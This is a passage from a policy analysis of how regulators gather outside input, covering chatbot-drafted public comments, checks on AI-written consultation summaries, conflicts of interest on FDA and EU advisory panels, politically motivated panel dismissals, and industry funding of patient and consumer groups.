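Machine writing is also not in itself a good reason to discount a comment. It matters more whether a real person or organisation stands behind the comment and whether its facts are correct. ACUS defines a comment as computer-generated if software produced its substance. That could include a comment from a two-person charity that used a chatbot to understand a 90-page consultation paper and draft a reply. Without that help, the charity might not have commented.

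The regulator can test for stolen names by writing to a random sample of commenters and asking whether they sent the comment. If 5% of the comments carry stolen names, a sample of 200 will include about ten of them. Many people will not answer, and a fraudster may have supplied a working address, so the number of denials is only a minimum count of the stolen names in the sample. Officials can also check the factual claims that would affect the rule, whoever made them. If they group comments by argument instead of by wording, they need to check each claim only once.

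### Summaries written by AI

Regulators have also begun to use language models to read the replies. In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day consultation on its national AI strategy and received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It used four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify common themes, and said this cut many months of work to weeks. It also used AI to analyse 32 reports by 28 experts it had appointed.

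The law professor Michael Geist objected that the government's published summary had softened the experts' advice. By his account, the experts argued in their reports that Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into business, and some blamed the government's slow procurement and delayed funding decisions. Some also thought that grants were protecting companies from having to find customers. The summary presented balanced priorities and left out the harder choices. The experts had also disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to move quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist says the summary described trust as an objective that everyone shared.

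If he is right, the summary's omissions seem more convenient for the government, which was summarising criticism of itself, than for industry. Companies would have welcomed some of the missing warnings.

Geist uploaded the experts' 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with the government's summary. A model asked to find disagreement will find some, so part of the contrast may come from his request. The comparison also doesn't show whether the government's models or its officials softened the summary. Readers can check Geist's account against the experts' reports, which the government published. They have no similar way to check the models' analysis of the public's responses, because the government did not publish those.

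### Checks a regulator can run

The following checks would suit any large consultation, and most of them need only a few people.

1. Publish the replies with the summary, after removing personal details. State the total number and the number that remain after grouping duplicates.
2. Ask two people to read 400 randomly chosen replies before they see the AI summary. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours per reader. If 10% of the sample raises a point, the share among all the replies is probably between 7% and 13%, and the summary should mention it.
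3. Read every submission from an organisation in full. A random sample will miss rare points, however important. If only five of 64,600 people notice a dangerous error in the draft, a sample of 400 has about a 3% chance of including any of them.
4. Test the software on a copy of the replies to which someone has added fifty invented ones, each making a distinct and unusual point. If only 20 of the points reach the list of issues that officials will see, the software is losing too much.
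5. Tell the software to list the competing positions on each question and to link every statement to the replies behind it. Officials can then follow a sample of the links and see whether the replies support the summary.
6. Keep the first version that the software produces, along with its instructions. If the published summary is milder, the record will show who changed it.
7. Before publication, send the draft summary to several contributors of each type and ask whether it states their views fairly. Include some who disagree with the regulator.

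## Choosing an expert panel

Unlike an open call, an expert panel lets the regulator choose who takes part, including people who would not have commented. That choice is also the weak point, because companies may have ties to the experts and politicians may control the appointments.

The most closely studied panels advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. The panels' votes seem to influence its decisions. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that a panel had endorsed and declined to approve 67% of those that a panel had opposed. The agency might have made many of the same decisions without the panels, but few commenters in an open call have such a direct role in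 the decision.

### Who appoints, and who decides when to ask

Setting up a panel takes at least six decisions. The table shows how the FDA makes them, based on Daval and Kesselheim's account and on *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009).

| Decision | The FDA's practice |
|---|---|
| Who nominates and appoints? | The agency advertises vacancies, recruits at professional meetings, screens the candidates and appoints them. |
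| Do members speak for themselves? | Most do. An industry representative also attends, without a vote. |
| Which ties disqualify? | A financial interest that the advice could affect, whether the member or a close relative holds it. |
| When can the agency waive the rule? | When it needs the member's expertise more than it fears the conflict. It must publish its reasons. |
| Who writes the questions? | Agency staff. |
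| Are votes public? | Yes. Members vote electronically, all at once, and the agency publishes the transcript. |

The FDA controls nearly all of this, including whether a panel meets at all. It held 50 panel meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Panels reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 and 6% of those approved in 2021. Daval and Kesselheim doubt that the pandemic explains much of the fall, since online meetings are easier to arrange. Even excellent members can't help if the regulator doesn't convene them, so it should say in advance which decisions will go to the panel. Congress has already decided this for American air quality standards by requiring the EPA to consult its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee on every revision.

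A regulator can also give up some of this control. Knowledge4Policy's *Can science advice mechanisms be both independent and policy relevant?* (2025) describes how, at the European Commission, independent scientists review the evidence and write the recommendations, while a secretariat inside the Commission makes sure that the advice is relevant to decisions the Commission faces. Advisers who work far from officials risk answering questions that officials don't need answered.

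### Balance, and the legal status of members

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs expert panels. Congress passed it partly because it feared advisory committees were giving industry improper influence over policy. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also calls for provisions to keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

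These requirements are weaker than they look. The National Academies point out that they clearly bind committees established by Congress, but bind those set up by the executive only "to the extent they are applicable", which the act does not define. Courts have also disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance requirement. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), a federal appeals court held that it could not review the balance of trade advisory committees. Walters, in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, proposed that courts approach the question through the committee's deliberative process.

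The act does not specify what makes a panel balanced, and that depends on the panel's task. A panel that checks whether an instrument measures benzene correctly needs chemists, and it hardly matters whether any of them represents a refinery. A panel that recommends how much benzene to allow has to weigh costs against health, so six toxicologists who agree with one another would not be a balanced panel, even if they were all independent.

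A panel member's legal status determines which ethics rules apply. Members who give their own judgement on the government's behalf serve as "special government employees" and must obey conflict-of-interest law. Members who present the views of a group, such as a trade association, serve as representatives and are exempt, because people expect representatives to be partial.

Agencies can misuse the distinction between representatives and independent experts. In *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, Robin Nazzaro (2008) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified that some agencies had wrongly appointed most or all of a committee's members as representatives. GAO (2004) had already reported this problem and asked for clearer direction on such appointments. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that the appointments needed review but denied that its guidance was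 at fault. A professor appointed as a representative can offer what sounds like independent expertise without passing the checks that apply to an independent expert. To prevent this, agencies should decide each member's status by what the member will do. A member asked for personal judgement should follow the conflict rules, while a representative should state a position and leave the technical votes to others.

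### Questions and votes

Whoever writes a panel's questions has considerable influence over its answers. Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA's voting questions varied widely in wording and substance. As they reproduce it, one question on the cancer drug olaparib asked whether the results supported accelerated approval or whether the decision should wait for another trial, yet the recorded answers are "yes" and "no". They recommend standard wording tied to the legal test, with at least one question worded so that it is clear whether the agency followed the panel's answer. The committee that advises on Medicare coverage rates its confidence in the evidence from 1 to 5, which gives officials more information than a majority vote alone.

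Panels also need enough time to question and deliberate. Daval and Kesselheim say that FDA panels often meet for five hours or more but typically get at most an hour and a half to ask questions, deliberate and vote. The company's presentation takes up much of the morning and largely repeats papers that members already have. Daval and Kesselheim suggest shortening or dropping the presentation. Shortening it seems better, because members need a chance to question the people who ran the trials.

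Not everyone wants panels to vote. As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf spoke of the "gladiator vote" and preferred panels that discussed general problems in drug development. But in a survey of current and former members covered in Pink Sheet's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, 95% agreed that panels reviewing a product should vote on its benefits and risks. CSPI (2024), a consumer group whose president, Peter Lurie, used to work at the FDA, also urged the agency to keep votes. Public votes let outsiders compare how members voted with their financial ties, and the studies below would have been impossible without them.

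### What FDA votes reveal about financial ties

For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie, Almeida and colleagues read the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug panels held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict. Only 1% of panel members' attendances ended in recusal. For 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, they also examined what would have happened if the members with conflicts had not voted.

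Every panel would have reached the same result without its conflicted members. The margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and the same at four. The other meetings had no conflicts to remove. Part of this apparent lean toward industry is arithmetic, because removing three members with ties from a panel that voted 12 to 0 cuts the margin from 12 votes to 9, whatever their motives were.

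The FDA later paid a consultancy to extend the study to 2008 and to panels on devices and biological products. Ackerley and colleagues found 139 meetings where someone with a conflict had voted. Removing those people would have changed seven results. Six of the changes would have created or broken a tie, and only one would have reversed a decision, a 9 to 6 vote in favour of a nasal flu vaccine for young children. When the researchers set unanimous votes aside, the conflicted members' tilt towards the product shrank. Removing them would have made 38 margins less favourable to the product and 27 more favourable. For members with ties to the product's own maker, the figures were 19 less favourable and 18 more favourable.

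Lurie's team also compared individual votes within each meeting. Members with ties to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely as members without ties to vote for the drug, while ties to its maker showed no clear effect. The FDA found this reassuring, because members who vote for a rival's drug are voting against the interest of the company that pays them. But Lurie's team noted that only 11 meetings could be used to test ties to the maker, and that the FDA may have screened out the worst cases beforehand. They also suggested that taking money from any drug company may be a sign of a friendlier attitude toward the whole industry.

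A larger study did find a bias toward the drug's maker, which the FDA calls the sponsor. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug panel meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reported odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column below converts them. The conversion assumes that members without ties vote for a drug 62% of the time, roughly the rate Daval and Kesselheim cite from another study.

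| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 62% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 65% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 71% |
| Sponsor's advisory board, no competitor | 4.97 | 89% |

Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) also reports that owning part of the sponsor, or being paid to speak for it, was associated with more favourable votes when the member had no ties to competitors.

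The two sets of findings are more compatible than they seem, because a real bias in individual members can leave nearly every outcome unchanged if few members have it. At a typical meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of members had a conflict, which is one or two people on a panel of twelve. If each is nine percentage points more likely to vote yes, the panel gains about a seventh of a yes vote on average, which will almost never change the result.

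Financial ties can still decide an outcome when many panel members have them. In 2005 an FDA panel considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had taken fees, according to Lurie and colleagues, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside their study because of its date and because the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.

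None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind, since a company probably invites people who already like its drug onto its advisory board. But the direction of cause matters less when deciding who should vote, because a panel full of a company's admirers is lopsided even if they are all sincere.

### Where to draw the line

Taken alone, the Lurie study could support either letting members with conflicts of interest vote or excluding them. If removing them hardly ever changes a result, the public loses little when they vote, and the regulator can exclude them without losing much. The case for exclusion is stronger in close votes and on panels with many conflicted members, where exclusion matters most. Capping the share of members with ties would address much of the problem. In 2007, after a dangerous painkiller had stayed on the market for years, Congress capped the FDA's conflict-of-interest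 waivers, but it removed the cap in 2012.

Pham-Kanter's results support a rule based on the kind of tie. A seat on a company's advisory board should weigh far more than a share in a university research grant, a difference that a simple count of ties would ignore. But her results do not show that members with several ties are unbiased. A rough calculation from her published figures puts the odds ratio for that group between about 0.77 and 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 she found for members tied only to the sponsor. She also told Relias Media that an adviser with one awkward tie might collect more to look impartial, and a rule that excused people paid by several companies would encourage this.

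A bigger reason not to apply this finding to a panel that advises on a rule is that ties to different companies may not offset each other. A decision about one drug can set its maker against competitors, so ties to both may pull in opposite directions, but a rule on factory emissions binds the whole industry, and every company may want it weaker. A member with contracts at five of those companies in effect has five ties to the sponsor. In the Lurie study, 34% of attendances at the FDA's meetings on general issues, which resemble rulemaking more closely, involved a conflict, compared with 23% at its meetings on specific products. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts disclosed at the general meetings.

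A sensible conflict-of-interest policy would bar anyone on such a panel from voting if they work for, own part of, advise or speak for a company that the proposed rule would bind, or did so in the past two years. Research grants paid to a university could be limited instead of banned. An official who grants a waiver should publish the tie, its value and a description of the search that failed to find anyone else.

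The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food for the EU, uses similar tools. Under its 2017 independence policy, people who have worked for or advised a company in a panel's field must wait two years before they can join, and industry may supply no more than 25% of an expert's research budget. Critics thought these rules too lax. That year Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted nearly half of EFSA's experts as having financial conflicts. The group counted ties to any company within EFSA's remit, while EFSA considered only whether a tie was relevant to the work of the expert's own panel. Members of the European Parliament also pressed for the waiting period to cover research funding. Much of this dispute is about definitions, which is a good reason to publish the ties themselves, so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

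### Do strict rules exclude the people who know most?

The usual objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that companies hire the best experts, so the rules leave panels with the second best. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a law-and-economics centre, reports that people inside and outside the FDA worry that stringent limits make the agency's decisions worse. Some evidence supports this concern. One FDA panel reviewed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Daval and Kesselheim cite a study of 16 meetings, which found that advisers who needed waivers had slightly more publications, citations and years of experience than the others.

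The lost experience is slight, however, and the FDA seems able to avoid most of the loss. From 2012 to 2018, fewer than 1% of its advisers took part under a waiver, even though Congress had lifted the cap. In the Lurie study, seven of the 16 panels kept conflicts to 20% of attendances or fewer. But medicine has many university experts to choose from. The objection is stronger in a young field where a handful of companies employ most of the specialists, and a regulator there may need to rely more on the three remedies below.

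An expert with ties to a regulated company can serve as a witness, who presents evidence and answers questions, then leaves before the panel deliberates. This gives the panel the expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote. But witnesses can slant a meeting too. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that ties affect members' votes. They found much stronger evidence for members of the public who spoke at meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in favour of the product under review. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in. Witnesses should therefore disclose their ties as fully as members do, and the panel should also hear from someone likely to disagree with them.

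Regulators should publish an itemised list of each panel member's ties, giving the company, the kind of tie, the amount and the dates. In 2002 the FDA began requiring more detailed disclosure at meetings on specific products, and members complied almost completely. But they stopped giving details that the new guidance left out, and the share of disclosures that named the competitor fell from 54% to 1%. Disclosure also did little to reduce the conflicts themselves. The FDA also reviews relationships that might only look like a conflict, which Daval and Kesselheim say turned out to be much more common than the conflicts the law prohibits. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) covers these relationships. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz,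 2026) points to another gap, which is that some lay members' organisations receive company money.

Most of these disclosures depend on members' honesty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* suggests checking them against Open Payments, a public database of what drug and device companies pay doctors and hospitals. It also criticizes the requirement that members fill in the same form before every meeting even when nothing has changed. A standing record that members update would save them time and give the public one place to look.

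Governments should fund independent research, because experts who take no industry money still need salaries and laboratories. Over ten or fifteen years, public grants can produce people who know the field and do not depend on the companies for money. This is slow and costs more than disclosure forms, but it is the only remedy that adds to the number of independent experts. It works only if the regulator then lets them serve on its panels.

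### When the appointing politician is the problem

In October 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. This argument has some merit, because a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to embarrass the agency. But the directive put no similar bar on scientists with industry funding. It also exempted grant holders from state, tribal and local governments, so it mainly removed university researchers.

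Two federal courts ruled against the directive in 2020. A district court in New York found that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the change. The appeals court in Washington held that the agency had failed to explain why it was departing from federal ethics rules, under which a grant did not automatically disqualify anyone. It also held that courts could review whether such a policy left committees unbalanced, a question the court in the 2008 trade committee case had refused to review. Neither court said that an agency could never exclude its own grant holders. The rulings require good reasons, which a more careful administrator might have supplied.

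An administration can change a panel faster by replacing its members than by changing the conflict-of-interest rules. In 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed everyone on the agency's Science Advisory Board and its clean air committee, saying that he was restoring scientific integrity after the previous administration. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of both bodies and gave much the same reason, saying that it was reversing the Biden administration's politicisation of the panels.

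In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and named eight replacements within days. The CDC has very rarely overruled this committee, so who sits on it matters a great deal. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest and said a clean sweep would restore public trust. According to PharmaVoice, he had earlier attacked the "weak enforcement" of conflict rules, though some reports suggest that estimates of conflicts across the health agencies were too high.

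A conflict of interest is a legitimate reason to remove an adviser, but it applies only to that person. The minister can name the member, the company and the payment, and keep the members who have no conflict. Dismissing the whole committee removes those members too. Defenders of such dismissals can reply that voters elected the government, not the panel, and that new leaders should not have to take advice from people their opponents chose. That is a fair argument for letting ministers openly reject a panel's advice, but a poor one for replacing the panel until its advice agrees with them, because the public can then no longer tell what the experts would have said.

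A regulator or legislature can make this harder. If terms are staggered, like the four-year terms of FDA panel members, a new minister inherits most of a panel and replaces it gradually. Outside bodies, such as scientific academies, can draw up the shortlist from which the minister appoints. The law can allow a minister to remove a member only for a published reason specific to that person. The conflict rules should also treat all money alike. Members should disclose company contracts, agency grants and campaign group fees, and the same test should apply to each, which is whether the payer stands to gain from the advice.

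## Patient councils and consumer panels

Experts can estimate how often a drug will cause a serious side effect, but people who have the disease are often better at judging whether the drug is worth the risk. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, patient representatives once argued for keeping a multiple sclerosis drug available despite serious risks, provided there were adequate precautions. An official recalled the case in EMA's *20 years of the PCWP* (2026) as an example of how differently patients and regulators can weigh benefits and risks.

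The drug's maker presumably wanted the same outcome. Patients can agree with a company and still be right, but the regulator needs to know that they reached their view independently. This is hard to establish because patient and consumer groups are usually short of money, and companies are often willing to fund them.

### The European Medicines Agency's working party

EMA's Patients' and Consumers' Working Party grew out of a workshop in 2002 and took its present form in 2006. At first, many regulators thought evaluating medicines was a job for experts. By EMA's account, meetings with patients changed their minds, beginning with HIV/AIDS activists who could discuss the scientific evidence as well as their own experience.

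To join the working party, a group must first qualify under the rules in EMA's *Assessment of patient, consumer and healthcare professional organisations’ compliance* (2018). It must be a non-profit with an interest in medicines and members across Europe. Patients or their carers must hold most of the seats on a patient group's governing body, and nobody who works for a drug company may vote there. Groups that qualify can then apply to the working party, which has a three-year mandate. In the latest round, EMA invited all eligible groups to apply, and its executive director chose among them (Silva and Bonafonte, *Call for PCWP and HCPWP mandate 2025-2028*, 2025).

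The working party now has 25 member organisations, according to EMA's *Patients' and Consumers' Working Party*. Most speak for people with a particular disease, such as haemophilia or Parkinson's, and a few, such as the European Consumers' Organisation, have a broader remit. Members of EMA's scientific committees also attend, but industry has no seats. An EMA official and a representative of the patient groups co-chair the meetings.

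Under EMA's *2025-2028 Work plan for the Patients’ and Consumers’ Working Party (PCWP)* (2026), the working party comments on general guidance, helps to make information leaflets readable and finds volunteers for EMA's other work. It does not discuss particular medicines or confidential details of EMA's procedures.

Patients influence decisions on individual drugs in other ways. EMA recruits and pays individual patients as experts, and EU law reserves seats for patients on some of EMA's scientific committees. These patients have the same voting rights as the other members, according to EUPATI (2015), a programme that trains patients for such work. A new EU law will also give patients seats on the main committee, which recommends whether to approve a medicine.

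It is hard to tell how much difference this makes, because most of the evidence for the working party's influence comes from EMA and from the group's current and former members. One of the working party's chairs said at the anniversary meeting that the agency should be more open about how patients' contributions affect its decisions.

### The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel

The Financial Services Consumer Panel advises the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial companies treat their customers. The FCA cannot abolish the panel, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires it to maintain one. The FCA advertises for members and appoints them, but the Treasury must approve the chair's appointment or dismissal. This gives a chair who annoys the regulator some protection.

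Members serve as individuals and do not represent organisations. The FCA pays them and provides a secretariat. It also shows the panel some of its plans before publishing them, so the panel can comment while a proposal is still easy to change. Financial companies have separate panels, so the consumer members can agree on their advice without needing the companies' agreement.

For years the panel asked for a rule that financial companies owe their customers a duty of care. In 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty took effect, which requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The panel can claim some of the credit, but Parliament had also ordered the FCA to consult on a duty of care.

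Other countries have similar panels. *Consumer Advisory Panels*, by CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people, draws on interviews with people who work with them. In one case, a panel warned that companies were mis-selling mobile phone plans to vulnerable customers, and the regulator imposed the second-largest fine in its history. In another, a panel objected to a plan to give financial companies longer to answer complaints, and the regulator required faster replies. All the interviewees were positive about their panels, which is encouraging, but people who work with a panel are unlikely to say it is useless.

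### Patient and consumer representatives at the FDA

The FDA seats lay members on the same committees as its experts. Consumer organisations nominate candidates for the consumer seats, then vote to choose among those the agency considers qualified. Patient representatives have the disease under discussion or care for someone who does. The FDA recruits, trains and pays them, and checks them for conflicts of interest. Both kinds of member usually vote on drug committees, but neither votes on device panels.

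Filling one or two lay seats will rarely decide a vote, but it lets lay members question the company in public. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports complaints from public-interest groups that many consumer seats were vacant or went to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. The public-interest groups may have wanted the seats for themselves, but their claim about vacancies is easy to check.

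Patients and consumers can want different things. Someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably want a drug that has only weak evidence. Someone who pays for that drug through insurance premiums, or who may need a reliable drug in ten years, may want the FDA to insist on a better trial. A regulator that needs both views should reserve seats for both groups.

### Who gets a seat, compared with open calls

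Non-business interests make up a much larger share of permanent committees than of participants in open calls. Arras and Beyers (2019), in *Access to European Union Agencies*, compared the committee members of nine EU agencies with the organisations that answered the agencies' open calls in 2013 and 2014. Non-business interests made up 21% of committee members and 6% of participants in open calls.

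| Agency | Regulated business, open calls | Regulated business, committees | Non-business, open calls | Non-business, committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50% | 7% | 2% | 45% |
| Chemicals | 44% | 28% | 2% | 30% |
| Banking | 77% | 37% | 2% | 23% |
| Insurance and pensions | 66% | 39% | 3% | 19% |
| Securities | 60% | 33% | 3% | 14% |
| Energy | 89% | 76% | 1% | 2% |
| Aviation | 65% | 72% | 11% | 16% |
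| Food | 24% | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| Railways | 43% | 75% | 43% | 17% |
| **All nine** | **54%** | **42%** | **6%** | **21%** |

The medicines agency stands out because it reserves its committees for patients and health professionals. Industry has other ways to reach the agency. Trade associations can qualify for direct involvement in its work, as EMA's *Pharmaceutical industry* explains, and every company that applies to sell a drug deals with the agency about that drug. The 7% figure therefore greatly understates industry's access.

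At the food, rail and aviation agencies, regulated businesses made up a larger share of committee members than of respondents to open calls. The rail figures mean little, because only seven organisations responded to that agency's calls. At the food and aviation agencies, non-business interests also had a larger share of the committees, while experts and businesses outside the regulated industry had a smaller share.

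Arras and Beyers also estimated that an otherwise average organisation had a 37% chance of having a committee seat if it was a non-business organisation and a 12% chance if it was a regulated business. The standard errors were 27 and 13 percentage points, so the size of the non-business advantage is very uncertain.

Non-business organisations had a statistically clear advantage only at the six of nine agencies whose founding laws name the kinds of interest to involve, so legislators seem to be partly responsible for that advantage. Such a law is not essential, though, because non-business interests held 30% of committee seats at the chemicals agency without one.

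The researchers' companion paper, Beyers and Arras's study of open calls, gives lower figures for non-business interests: 12% of committee members and 5% of participants in open calls. The second figure is lower because the companion paper includes public authorities, adds the telecoms regulators and counts an organisation again each time it takes part. Leaving out the public authorities alone raises the 5% to nearly 6%.

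The gap between 12% and 21% is harder to explain, because the companion paper does not show how it calculated 12%. Public authorities may again be the reason. For the first paper's 82 non-business seats to make up 12% of the total, the committees would need about 680 members, 300 more than that paper counts. The concentration index also suggests that the companion paper counted extra members, since that paper reports 0.53 for the food agency's committees, while the shares in the first paper give about 0.35. On either set of figures, the non-business share in committees was more than twice that in open calls.

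### Do seats bring voice?

At the banking agency, non-business interests made up 2% of participants in open calls but 23% of committee members. To study what happens once non-business members are appointed, Redert and Bursens (2024), in *Understanding bias better*, interviewed 13 members of three advisory councils at the EU's banking agency and its insurance and pensions agency. Each council has 30 members, including at least five independent academics, and the law requires a balance between companies, employees and consumers.

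Eleven of the 13 members said that discussions mainly aimed at agreement, and some had changed their own minds. But 11 also said that they or their colleagues defended their interests in meetings, and nine described disagreements that the council could not settle. The council recorded a minority opinion in its advice in those cases. Redert and Bursens point out that this option makes real consensus less necessary. The option still seems worth keeping, because an agreed text can hide an objection that the regulator ought to hear.

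Consumer members had more trouble with the work itself. Ten interviewees described the discussions as technical, and many topics required inside information that only the companies and the agency had. One said that as the issues became more technical, the discussion was increasingly between the agency and business representatives. Another said that some consumer members fell back on anti-business opinions when they lacked facts.

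Much of the companies' advantage came from drafting. A small working group of members who volunteered wrote the first version of each piece of advice. The agencies paid for non-business members' travel and accommodation for full meetings, but paid nothing for working groups or informal events. Business members could ask their legal teams for help, so they often led the drafting. Consumer members had to choose a few topics to work on and react to other people's texts on the rest. Some members hardly spoke during their term.

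A council like this could be worse than none if the regulator presents its advice as the balanced view of everyone concerned. One member worried that a group dominated by industry could make a policy look legitimate when it was not.

The study is small and records members' impressions. Of the 13 interviewees, only two represented business, while four represented consumers and five were academics. The researchers did not test whether the councils' advice changed any rules. Finance is also an unusually hard subject for lay members, because bank customers know very little about their bank's capital, whereas patients with haemophilia know things about living with the disease that no company can look up. Even so, several of the problems members described, such as unpaid drafting, would be cheap to fix.

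### Who pays the groups

A group that cannot afford staff may seek funding from the companies affected by the rules. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies. The share of groups that took industry money ranged from 20% to 83% across studies, and only about 27% of the funded groups disclosed it on their websites. In the four studies that compared funding with groups' positions on controversial issues, funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

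*Hall of Mirrors*, by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), examined corporate donations and comments on American federal rules from 2003 to 2016. The researchers found three patterns:

- Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did.
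- When a company's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had said.

The title refers to the risk that a regulator will mistake one company's argument for several independent ones. The findings do not prove that donations buy comments, because a company may give money to a group that it already expects to take its side. In either case, the regulator is misled if it does not know about the money.

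The EMA limits industry funding but does not ban it. If a group gets more than 20% of its income from industry, the money must come from at least three companies, and no company may supply the majority of its income. A group could therefore get 90% of its income from industry, with 40% from one company, 30% from another and 20% from a third.

This rule makes it harder for one company to control a group, which matters most when the group comments on that company's drug. It helps much less when all the companies want the same thing, as they often do on general policy. EMA's working party discusses only general matters, where the rule is weakest.

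EMA has tightened its disclosure rules over time. When it reviewed its 2005 rules, HAI Europe's *EMA reviews transparency criteria* called for groups to publish the name of every funder, the amount, and its share of their budget. HAI campaigns for access to medicines and has a seat on the working party. EMA's *Revised criteria to be fulfilled by patients' and consumers' organisations* required groups to report their funding to the agency each year, but only encouraged them to publish it. EMA has since made it compulsory to publish the list of funders, industry's total share and the largest company's share. Groups report the amount each company gave to EMA, but do not have to publish it.

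Groups confirm each year that they still meet the rules, and EMA fully checks up to a fifth of them at random. Even if it always checks a fifth, about half will complete a three-year term without a full check.

### In defence of funded patient groups

Patient groups have good reasons to take money from drug companies. A group for a rare disease may have a few hundred members, many of them too ill to raise funds, and a drug company may be the only organisation willing to pay for its office. Without that money the group might close, and the regulator would hear from nobody with the disease.

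Patients can also learn things from working with companies that are useful to a regulator. A patient who has helped design a trial may well notice when another trial measures the wrong thing. When EMA consulted on tighter conflict-of-interest rules for its experts in 2024, EFA, a federation of allergy and airways patients' groups, objected that patients are not companies and that those who join company research projects or advisory boards do so to improve care.

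Patients and companies also both want new drugs to reach the market, so the multiple sclerosis patients might have said the same things even if no company had given them money.

These are good arguments for listening to company-funded groups, but weaker ones for giving them the seats meant to balance industry. Patients and companies want different things when a drug costs too much or its maker resists another safety trial, and a group that depends on the maker for funding will find it hard to speak up. Public funding for these groups, or for professional advocates for the public, would help.

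### Rules for setting up a council

The founding law should reserve seats for patients or consumers and specify which other interests need a place. The regulator should advertise every vacancy and let an outside body draw up the shortlist, so that it does not choose its own critics. Members should have time for the work. One member of the EU's financial councils compared the selection of members to sudoku, because the agency had to balance expertise, affiliation, nationality and gender, sometimes at the expense of competence. A wider search would ease those trade-offs.

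Each group should publish every payment from the regulated industry, with the company's name, the amount and its share of the group's income. A regulator could reserve at least half of the non-business seats for groups that get less than 10% of their income from the industry. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, so the regulator should check how many groups would qualify before setting it. For a council that advises on rules for a whole industry, the limit should apply to the industry's total contribution, however many companies supply it. Groups above the limit could still give evidence. The regulator should check every group's accounts at least once a term.

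New panel members need to learn how the regulator makes decisions and which decisions are still open. They also need continuing help with long papers, which an analyst working for the lay members could summarise. The analyst could also find independent data and help draft advice. CGAP suggests using panels to train consumer associations more widely, which would also produce candidates for future vacancies.

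The regulator should pay members for reading, drafting and working groups as well as full meetings. Paying ten members €400 a day for 25 days a year would cost €100,000. If an organisation's employee does the work, the money should go to the organisation. Company employees do not need the payment, since their employers already pay them to attend. Members may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, so the regulator should fix the rate for the whole term and have no power to cut it.

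Limiting members to two three-year terms would give other groups a chance to serve. Bere's *New PCWP/HCPWP mandates 2016-2019* reports that when EMA renewed its working party in 2016, it asked existing members whether they wanted to stay and invited other eligible groups to apply. Members of one advisory body also tend to sit on others. In Arras and Beyers's data, about half of the committee members also sat on one of the European Commission's expert groups. The drawback of rotation is that new members take time to learn the subject, while companies can always send someone experienced. Changing a third of the seats each year would let newcomers learn from experienced members. Where only one group represents patients with a disease, the regulator could let it keep its seat and ask it to send someone new.

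## Funding advocates for the public and seating them in negotiations

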